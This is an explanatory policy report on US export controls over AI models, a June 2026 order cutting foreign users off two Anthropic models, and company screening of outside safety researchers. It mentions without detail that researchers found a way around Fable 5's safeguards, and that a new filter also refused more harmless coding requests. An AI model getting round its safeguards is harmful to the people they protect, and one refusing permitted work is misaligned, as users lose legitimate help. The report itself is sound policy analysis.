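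Outputs are the least predictable of the four. According to Just Security, a model's answer can be controlled technology, depending on what it contains. If so, a company could make a deemed export when a model answers a foreign employee's question, even if BIS doesn't control the model itself. The risk is highest with unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. An answer that only repeats published information should be exempt, but someone has to recognise that the information is already published.

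### Remote use

Most outside researchers only send queries to a company's server. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has said for years in published advice that renting out computing power over a network isn't an export.

BIS (2009) told a company that had asked about cloud computing that a provider doesn't need to ask about a customer's nationality, because it sends the customer no goods, software or technology. But a provider that also sends non-public manuals or gives technical help may be exporting technology. US persons also need a licence for any service that they know will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and "knowing" includes being aware that this is highly probable.

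In January 2011, BIS issued a second opinion, which said that cloud companies generally don't need licences for foreign IT administrators who maintain their systems. BIS reasoned that the provider isn't the exporter of its customers' data, a principle that Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) traces to the 2009 opinion. But an AI company can't rely on this reasoning if it shows foreign staff its own controlled technology, because a company's own model isn't its customers' data.

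BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers the situation closest to using a chatbot, in which customers run an application on a US server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, even when foreign governments used certain restricted encryption programs. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context". This caveat matters more for an AI model than for most programs, because a model can write technical instructions that nobody stored on the server.

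BIS also did not have white-box access in mind, which gives a researcher more than a program's output. The 2014 reasoning therefore applies well to ordinary queries but less well to deep access.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that all three opinions were still on BIS's website after the June 2026 directive, which contradicted them by treating remote use of a model as a release. It also points to a bill in Congress that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

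The *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This could cover people inside the United States, such as a Brazilian student in California who uses a server in Oregon. BIS would still have to write the regulations and establish that a model, or some part of it, is an item under its jurisdiction.

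The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A Senate version has sponsors from both parties. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists the House bill as pending in the Senate Banking Committee. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* named three other technology bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. If the Senate doesn't pass the remote-access bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

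BIS has restricted remote access to chips without waiting for Congress. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China or certain other countries. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant exception to the 2009 advice. But the rule depends on where the customer's company has its headquarters, so it doesn't affect a Chinese citizen at an American university.

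### Three researchers

Suppose Lin Yue, the invented researcher, had worked for an American AI company as a Chinese citizen with a green card. The company could have stopped at the third step and let her see source code that BIS controls for China, or ITAR technical data. But she couldn't have emailed the code to her old supervisor, because that would have been an ordinary export to China.

Her colleague Arjun, also invented, is an Indian citizen on an H-1B work visa. Shipman & Goodwin's *New Guidance for Foreign Employee Export License Applications* explains that when his employer sponsors him, it must tell the immigration authorities whether an export licence is needed. The company therefore has to classify its technology before he arrives. If the code he needs is EAR99, he can probably start work on it at once. If sending it to India would require a licence, and no exception applies, he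 has to wait for BIS to grant one. If he had become a permanent resident of Britain before moving to the United States, and had kept that status, the company would check the rules for Britain instead.

Suppose that Arjun's manager then asks him to test an unreleased model for knowledge of chemical weapons. Being allowed to read the code doesn't necessarily mean he is allowed to see the model's answers. The company has to consider whether ITAR would apply to anything the model might produce.

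A British academic in London uses the same company's public interface. Because she is outside the United States, anything exported to her would be an ordinary export, not a deemed one. Under BIS's cloud opinions she receives no software, so the company doesn't need a licence just to let her use the model. But an answer that contained controlled technology could be an export to Britain. If she showed that answer to an Indian colleague in London, that could count as a "deemed reexport" to India, though BIS provides exceptions for some such releases.

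The cloud opinions would no longer apply if the company sent her the weights. If she flew to San Francisco and the company showed her its source code, that would be a deemed export to Britain.

### The ban on citizenship discrimination

Hiring only US citizens is usually illegal, though it would be the simplest way for a company to avoid these requirements. WilmerHale's *Despite Midterms Shake-Up, Companies Should Continue To Prepare For Enhanced Scrutiny* (2026) summarises the two main laws. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with at least four employees from discriminating by citizenship status, and a section of the Justice Department enforces it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by national origin, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces it.

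Export law takes its definition of "protected individuals" from the immigration statute that bans citizenship-status discrimination, so the two sets of rules mostly fit together. An employer generally can't turn away refugees, people with asylum or most people who recently became permanent residents for not being citizens, and it doesn't need an export licence for them either. The immigration statute doesn't protect people on work visas from citizenship-status discrimination, though Title VII still covers them. An employer can hire only citizens where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, as with most jobs that need a security clearance.

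The Justice Department has accused several employers of applying export rules too broadly. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay $132,000 after the department found that it had kept non-citizens and dual citizens off a project involving ITAR data. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000. It had combined its export checks with its right-to-work checks, and had required permanent residents to show a foreign passport. The department sued SpaceX the same year, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying, and refused to hire them, by wrongly claiming that export law ruled them out. It dropped the case in February 2025, before any court had ruled on the allegations.

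An AI company that advertised safety jobs for "US citizens only, because of export controls" would be making a similar mistake. BIS says that the EAR do not regulate employment. A company can hire a foreign researcher, give her work that needs no licence, and apply for a licence if she needs controlled technology. This is slower than rejecting her, and some managers may prefer to choose a citizen without saying why. It is not possible to tell from the settlements how often this happens, because they cover only employers who left evidence.

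The Justice Department now puts more effort into pursuing employers that it accuses of preferring foreign workers. In October 2026 the software company Cloudera settled a claim that it had told applicants for certain jobs to write to an email address that rejected their messages, while telling the government that it could find no qualified Americans. Employers must search for qualified Americans before they can sponsor most foreign workers for a green card. The same month, the Labor Department suspended eight employers from the sponsorship programme, including several large technology companies. Someone like Arjun at one of those companies would find it harder to get the green card that would free him from the deemed-export rule.

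## The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone, and the department withdrew the requirement 18 days later. According to the research firm Gartner, cited in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

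Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

### From voluntary review to a licence requirement

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order on government testing of new models. Lobbying had reportedly cut the testing period from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order made the reviews voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing, so it gave officials no means of stopping a release.

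Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch days earlier, according to people close to the matter cited in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

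On Friday 12 June, officials and Anthropic's leaders held a series of tense calls. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*). At 5.21 that afternoon the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. A person close to the company said it had 90 minutes to comply.

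Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, by which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for a named item, without making a general rule. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS doesn't need their approval to send one of these letters. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that there had been no interagency review in this case (S&P Global, 2026).

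### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The letter covered all exports of the models from the United States and access by foreign persons inside the country. Anthropic could have prevented much of the export by blocking users abroad, but a student in the United States on a visa may have the same kind of email address, bank card and internet connection as a citizen. To tell them apart, the company would have had to check passports or immigration papers for a service, Fable 5, that was available to hundreds of millions of people.

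Lutnick may have wanted this result. Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, a copy of a Wall Street Journal reporter's post, recounts an exchange between Lutnick and Amodei that Friday. Amodei said the ban on foreign use meant Anthropic couldn't offer the model at all, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The official who spoke to Axios also said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own defences were stronger, which might take a few weeks.

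If these accounts are right, officials mainly wanted the model withdrawn because they were worried about software safeguards. Export law let them act quickly, but it restricts access by location and citizenship, so the order barred foreign nationals.

### Anthropic's foreign researchers

The letter also applied to Anthropic's own staff, whose immigration status the company knew. If Arjun, the invented Indian engineer on an H-1B visa, had been testing Fable 5 at Anthropic, he would have lost access that evening, but the order gave the company no reason to cut off a colleague with a green card. Anthropic did not say in either of its two announcements about the episode how many employees lost access or what work they had to stop.

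A rumour soon spread that one of them was Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic a month earlier to lead a research team. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, Karpathy has a green card, so he is a US person and the ban didn't apply to him, but the article's headline says he was locked out because he isn't American. Anthropic declined to confirm details about individual employees.

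Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter used the export regulations' definition of a foreign national, which is narrower than the ordinary one and excludes permanent residents. Anthropic's public statement referred to "any foreign national", so readers could easily assume that the order barred permanent residents too.

Other companies worried that they would face similar orders. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that applying the rule generally might make it illegal to develop frontier models, because all the major laboratories employ so many foreigners to work on them.

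Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, but left the idea out of the June executive order because of industry opposition. The State of AI, summarizing the same reporting, says OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued against such limits. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the letter had offered companies help with vetting their staff, so the administration doesn't seem to have had a settled policy.

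### The exemptions and the withdrawal

Lutnick eased the rule for Mythos 5 in a second letter, dated 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

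For users outside Anthropic, access now depended on their employer. An Indian engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but one at a university could not. Nor could a British government tester, since the approved list was entirely American, according to Chatham House.

The letter didn't change the restrictions on Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign researchers could use the version with fewer safeguards without a licence, while the company still needed one to show them Fable 5, the safer version. This would make more sense if the government was still negotiating over Fable 5's safeguards and public release, since it makes little sense as a judgement about the danger these researchers posed.

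Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is striking because the administration's executive order had ruled out licensing four weeks earlier.

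Anthropic had trained an extra filter, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* says Fable 5 came back with a system for verifying nationality. Anthropic's announcement mentions no such system and says the model would be available to users globally. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations at first, while Anthropic and the government discussed adding other partners at home and abroad.

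### The two legal grounds

Lawyers could study the first letter once Bloomberg published it on 16 June. It cited two provisions.

One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Under the Act's definition, technology has to be necessary for some item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identifies one. The firm also thinks the Commerce Department had never before treated a whole model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department could reply that Congress wrote the section for technologies too new to be on any list, but it would still have to show that a model fits the definition.

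The other is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear some factual basis. But the rule covers only certain countries, and the letter required a licence for every country. The rule doesn't seem to justify cutting off a Canadian programmer in Toronto, unless the government believes that the models are likely to reach a hostile intelligence service through people like him. The Harvard essay adds that the letter didn't specify which military intelligence uses the models would make possible.

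A further objection to both grounds is that, even if BIS can control the models, using one over the internet may not count as a "release". A customer never sees the weights, architecture or code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS's opinions on cloud computing also favour Anthropic.

According to the essay, the government will probably argue that foreign companies could use Fable 5 for distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its object code with great effort, yet the regulations don't treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export. The comparison is good, though distillation may be easier to do on a large scale.

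These objections are weaker for researchers with access to a model's weights, because the essay accepts that giving someone the weights is probably a release. A court could decide that chatting with Fable 5 is not an export and still uphold a licence requirement for a foreign employee who works directly with the weights, provided that BIS had validly controlled those weights. The order may therefore have been easiest to defend legally where it applied to some of Anthropic's own foreign researchers.

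The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised the possibility of treating a model's particular answers as the controlled technology, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole.

Anthropic might also have claimed the exclusion for published software. That defence seems doubtful to me for a closed model like Fable 5, which the public could use but not download.

 

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control based on technical criteria, using a category the regulations reserve for new technologies. Every developer would then know which models worried the government.

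Members of Congress also had doubts about the order. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), dated 18 June, called it a significant new use of export control powers, with consequences for the wider American AI industry.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. It used Fable 5 to build its product, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

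Legion asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the export control statute. It also argued that the models or their answers qualified as "informational materials," which emergency-powers law protects from government control.

The court never ruled on these arguments. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped the case days after news of the withdrawal. The government can therefore try the same legal theory again, and the next company to receive such a letter will have no judgment to rely on.

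### The government's case and its critics

Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them [Anthropic] for hours to work with us". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the problem was serious but that Anthropic should be able to resolve it easily.

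At the July hearing, a congresswoman asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm it and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

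Anthropic's own claims support part of this case. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If officials believed that the public could access those abilities through Fable 5, they had reason to act within hours. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

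Anthropic replied that officials had misjudged the evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could produce the same results. The company supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process. It argued that if governments withdrew every model with a narrow weakness, no company could release a new one.

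Anthropic based its reply on its own tests, and it had an interest in the result. But Kessler told Congress that the department's risk assessments come from CAISI, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own experts had a higher opinion of the original safeguards than the order suggests.

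Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that nobody can fully fix such bypasses and that OpenAI's and Google's models probably had similar abilities. She said export control was "very poorly suited" to the problem because it kept the model from allied governments just when they were supposed to be using it for defence.

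More than 100 cybersecurity specialists made a similar point in an open letter, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that Chinese models were only months behind. On this view, the order slowed defenders more than attackers.

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would return to China. Nobody has shown that they did, though 18 days is little time to move to another country. Others suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already suing the Pentagon for designating the company a supply-chain risk. Officials denied any connection, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly linked the two disputes.

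### What foreign bodies lost

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is the best-documented case. After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic invited the European Commission to arrange access to Mythos for the agency. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported in early June that ENISA couldn't use the model yet, because the EU first had to set up security safeguards. The order seems to have interrupted negotiations over an offer, although some later accounts say that the EU had access and lost it.

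ENISA and Anthropic still planned to meet on 18 June, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. It may use the model only for defence and doesn't have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine. The order can't explain the whole delay, since ENISA waited another ten weeks after the order's withdrawal and the parties had spent months discussing the terms.

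In Britain, the MP and former armed forces minister Al Carns said that researchers had been studying the model when "a foreign government" switched it off. He didn't name a researcher, an institution or a study. UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, so at least some of its work was already done. As a foreign government body, it would have needed a licence or an exemption to continue that work during the ban, and the June exemptions went only to American organisations.

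No safety researcher seems to have published a first-hand account of the order interrupting a study. The models had been public for only three days, and researchers could still use Anthropic's older ones, including Claude Opus 4.8. Employees who lost access may also be unable to discuss unpublished work. The documented losses from these 18 days are mostly commercial and defensive, though Chatham House plausibly argues that cutting off foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments need in a shared crisis.

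### GPT-5.6 and the months since July

While the controls were in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next release. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI confirmed it would first offer GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners. The government had vetted these partners, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to make the models more widely available.

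OpenAI was responding to a request, so the government didn't need to argue that using a model is an export. Access also depended on affiliation rather than citizenship. An American academic could have used Fable 5 under the June order if Anthropic had been able to check her citizenship, but she couldn't use GPT-5.6 at first unless she belonged to an approved organisation. A list of trusted partners can be as hard for an independent safety researcher to get past as a nationality rule.

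Officials have continued to work on the voluntary system. At a meeting on 4 August, they told AI companies that they planned to review only certain types of model, according to *White House readies AI framework to review security risks* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The San Juan Daily Star. In late July, PYMNTS had reported that some industry representatives hesitated to press the White House for answers because it might respond with more export controls.

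No similar nationality order against another model has become public since July, but is-informed letters are private. The public would soon notice a letter that shut down a popular product, but one about foreign employees' access to an unreleased model could stay secret for much longer. In November, officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly because disclosure would avoid new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing (The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

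## How AI companies screen outside researchers

AI companies can turn outside researchers away without a government order, and they often don't explain why. RUSI traces the practice back to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners. Since then, companies have set their own conditions, with no common standard for who should get access. They ask little of people who study public models, and much more of those who want a model with fewer safeguards.

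### Countries and owners

Anthropic doesn't offer its API, which lets a researcher's own programs query a model, in countries where Claude isn't officially available. This restriction applies to safety researchers too, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* sets a similar condition for applicants. These rules depend on a person's location rather than nationality, so a Chinese postdoc in Boston can use Claude, but an American professor on sabbatical in Shanghai can't.

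In September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations from using Claude, wherever they operate, if their ownership puts them under control from an unsupported region such as China (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). This includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. A smaller stake could presumably count too if it gave the owner control.

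Anthropic said that companies from restricted regions had been getting access to Claude through foreign subsidiaries, but didn't say how many. It argued that China and similar states can legally compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also worried that the companies would use Claude's answers to train competing models.

This rule is based on a researcher's employer rather than her nationality. If Arjun, the invented Indian engineer, took a safety job at a Singapore laboratory owned by a Chinese company, he couldn't use Claude there, and neither could an American colleague. A Chinese citizen at an American university could use it. It is less clear how the rule applies to universities, because few of them have owners in the usual sense. The overseas campus of a Chinese state university might count as an organisation under Chinese control, but the 50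 per cent test mentions only ownership by companies.

### Credits for public models

Both companies give safety researchers free credits. Applicants face little screening, but they only get what any paying customer could buy.

Anthropic asks about the applicant's team and topic, and reviews applications on the first Monday of each month. Successful applicants normally get $1,000 in credits. The company receives thousands of applications a month and doesn't reply to the ones it rejects. Rejected applicants can still buy credits and start work.

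OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits. It says it especially wants to help those with limited institutional resources, but applicants must have an active affiliation with a university, another research organisation or a non-profit that does research. OpenAI checks that the applicant and the institution are genuine. It reviews applications four times a year and issues credits about four to six weeks after each review, so someone who just misses a review could wait more than four months. Researchers who move to another university can't take their credits with them.

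Neither programme exempts researchers from the company's usage policy. Researchers who study jailbreaks have to send the kind of prompts the policy forbids, and Anthropic takes action when an organisation's violations reach a certain rate. Anthropic suggests that these researchers apply to its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding ways past the safeguards, or, if they already work closely with an Anthropic employee, that the employee ask the company to approve an exemption for their account. At OpenAI, researchers who think the company suspended their account by mistake can appeal.

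Anthropic's programme doesn't lead to unreleased models either. The company reserves these for a very small number of testing partners.

### Identity checks

Researchers who want fewer restrictions usually have to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an individual shows a passport, driving licence or national identity card to Persona, an outside verification company, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries, but only physical originals. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Persona keeps the images, but Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

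A person who fails Anthropic's screening can try again several times and then ask the company for help. People whose accounts Anthropic has banned can appeal through a separate form.

Anthropic doesn't list citizenship as a condition, though a passport shows it. Even so, in June the company wouldn't always have been able to tell from these checks which users were foreign persons. A Chinese passport doesn't show whether its holder has a green card, and a driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship.

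### Anthropic's cybersecurity programmes

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lifts some of Claude's blocks on cybersecurity requests for verified users, and since October 2026 it has had three tiers.

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. An individual can apply with an identity document and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

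Anthropic's Red Team Access is only for organisations, which can use it to write exploits and to attack systems with the owner's permission. A company's in-house team must show that the company has a serious security programme, and that its testers have professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A small testing firm needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. All applicants must confirm that they carry out background checks, so Anthropic seems to rely on employers to vet individual users. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but is currently taking longer.

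Specialized Access is for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids and payment networks between banks. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government and gives no target time for a decision. Officials can therefore influence which organisations get this access, even without an export order.

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave reasons an organisation might not qualify, such as its legal environment, the risk that someone would divert the model's capabilities, and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to give them access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. Most of this depends on the organisation's country and customers, which an individual researcher can't change. By December Anthropic had removed the list from the page, though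 it may well still apply the same criteria.

Members of Project Glasswing move to Specialized Access and need no new review for current models. Fortune (2026) describes Glasswing as invitation-only. It began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations and grew to roughly 200 in June, with new partners in more than 15 countries, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic announced the expansion ten days before the Commerce Department's order cut off foreign users.

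In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described another way to reach more people. The company reasoned that the main danger comes from users who can steer the model directly, so it began to put Mythos 5 inside security products that give customers a finished result, such as a suggested patch, without letting them write prompts. This makes sense for a hospital that wants to fix its software, but it doesn't help safety researchers, who need to prompt the model themselves.

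### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched its equivalent, Daybreak, in May 2026. In August it added two tiers, Blue and Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and sign in with a physical security key. They also go through a government ID check and "know-your-customer" checks like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI then weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion probably favours people with an established reputation.

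Red gives approved organisations access to specialised hacking models. It also reduces refusals by OpenAI's strongest general models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which keep their standard safeguards under Blue. An independent researcher can therefore get fewer refusals from some of OpenAI's models but not from its most capable ones.

Daybreak isn't available in every region, and IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI was tightening its restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. If someone fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the decision or tell them what the checks found. OpenAI recently admitted to a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. Those users had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

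Both companies designed these programmes for people who use a model to secure software. The uses they list don't include measuring what the model can do, so an evaluator testing how well Mythos writes exploits may have trouble describing her work on the form. Anthropic's programme also doesn't help someone who studies biological risks, because it leaves the biology safeguards in place.

Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. A researcher who finds a weakness in the safeguards could therefore reveal her methods to the company before she publishes.

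### The schemes compared

None of the published instructions makes citizenship a condition, although an application form could still ask about it.

| Scheme | Who can apply | What they must supply | Location or nationality rule | Time to a decision | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researcher credits | Safety researchers | Details of team and topic | Countries where Claude is available | Monthly review | No reply or reasons |
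| OpenAI researcher credits | People at research institutions | Proposal, affiliation | Countries where the API is available | Quarterly review, then 4–6 weeks | New application |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | ID or business details, description of work | Claude's country and ownership rules | Two days (target) | Reapply after seven days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Proof of security work, confirmation of background checks | Same | Two weeks (target), now longer | Reapply after seven days; may get a lower tier |
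| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems | Same, with US government review | No target | Reapply after seven days; may get a lower tier |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue, individual route | Adults with a paid plan | Government ID, security key, intended use | Not available in every region | Not stated | Retry if offered; support can't overrule |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Stronger verification, security controls | Not available in every region | Not stated | Support can't overrule |

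### Brokers and researchers with no institution

A researcher without an institution can buy access to public models and apply for Anthropic's credits, Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. She can't apply on her own for the stronger tiers, even with a spotless record and years of experience. The companies have some reason for this, since an organisation can take legal responsibility, control its staff's computers and stop someone who misbehaves, while an individual can offer only her promise. But the rule also means that the same researcher can qualify by joining a testing firm and lose access when she leaves.

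A researcher might try to get access through an intermediary, such as an evaluation organisation with its own agreement. This is easy for public models. Anthropic suggests that a research programme with many members open one account, which lets the programme share credits and add or remove collaborators. However, Anthropic counts violations for the whole organisation, so one member's jailbreaking could get everyone into trouble.

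For the stronger tiers, the broker has much less freedom. Under OpenAI's contract for organisations, a customer can give access only to its own personnel who need it. The customer can't share its credentials with a third party, or otherwise pass on the capabilities, without OpenAI's written consent. The customer is responsible for everything anyone does with those credentials. If someone breaks the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

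Anthropic similarly allows an organisation with Red Team or Specialized Access to add only members of the team it named in its application, all of whom must meet the tier's security requirements. If a company relies on outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to submit its own application. A firm can use the model on a customer's behalf with separate approval, but the customer receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, not the model's raw output.

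Suppose a British evaluation firm with Red Team Access wants help from an independent researcher in Nairobi. Before giving her access, the firm would have to add her to the named team, check her background, and have her work on a computer it controls. Alternatively, its own staff could run her experiments and send her a report, but this would be slow and she couldn't follow up on an odd answer. If the firm can't do either, she can only use the public model. The firm has to apply the AI company's screen and faces the consequences of any mistake, so it has good reason to prefer people it can check easily.

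These contracts cover cybersecurity programmes. Pre-deployment testers' own contracts may be more generous or stricter.

### Fellowships and embedded evaluators

Researchers without an institution can also seek access through a fellowship. Anthropic's Fellows Program pays people to do safety research with its staff for several months. Applicants need work authorisation in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, according to Signpost News. This requirement depends on the right to work rather than citizenship, so an Indian citizen who can work in London would qualify, but most researchers in India would not. Arjun might also have difficulty taking part, because an H-1B visa normally lets him work only for the employer that sponsored it.

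In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. The evaluators would presumably see much more than the users of any programme described above, including unreleased models. Neither company appears to have published rules for vetting them or announced whether foreign nationals can take part.

The deemed-export rule would apply to embedded evaluators as it does to employees, whoever paid them. The companies also have to decide how much they can investigate evaluators without gaining the power to choose friendly ones. An evaluator who depends on the company's security department for her pass has a reason not to annoy the company. Vetting by a separate body could reduce this problem, but the company would then have to trust that body's judgement.

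### Mythos 5.1 and UK AISI

Government evaluators also depend on a company's permission, as UK AISI found in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, at first only to approved Glasswing partners. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had given the model to comparable American organisations for testing before release, but not to the institute. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time the institute had missed a major model before its launch. TNW hadn't independently verified the FT's report.

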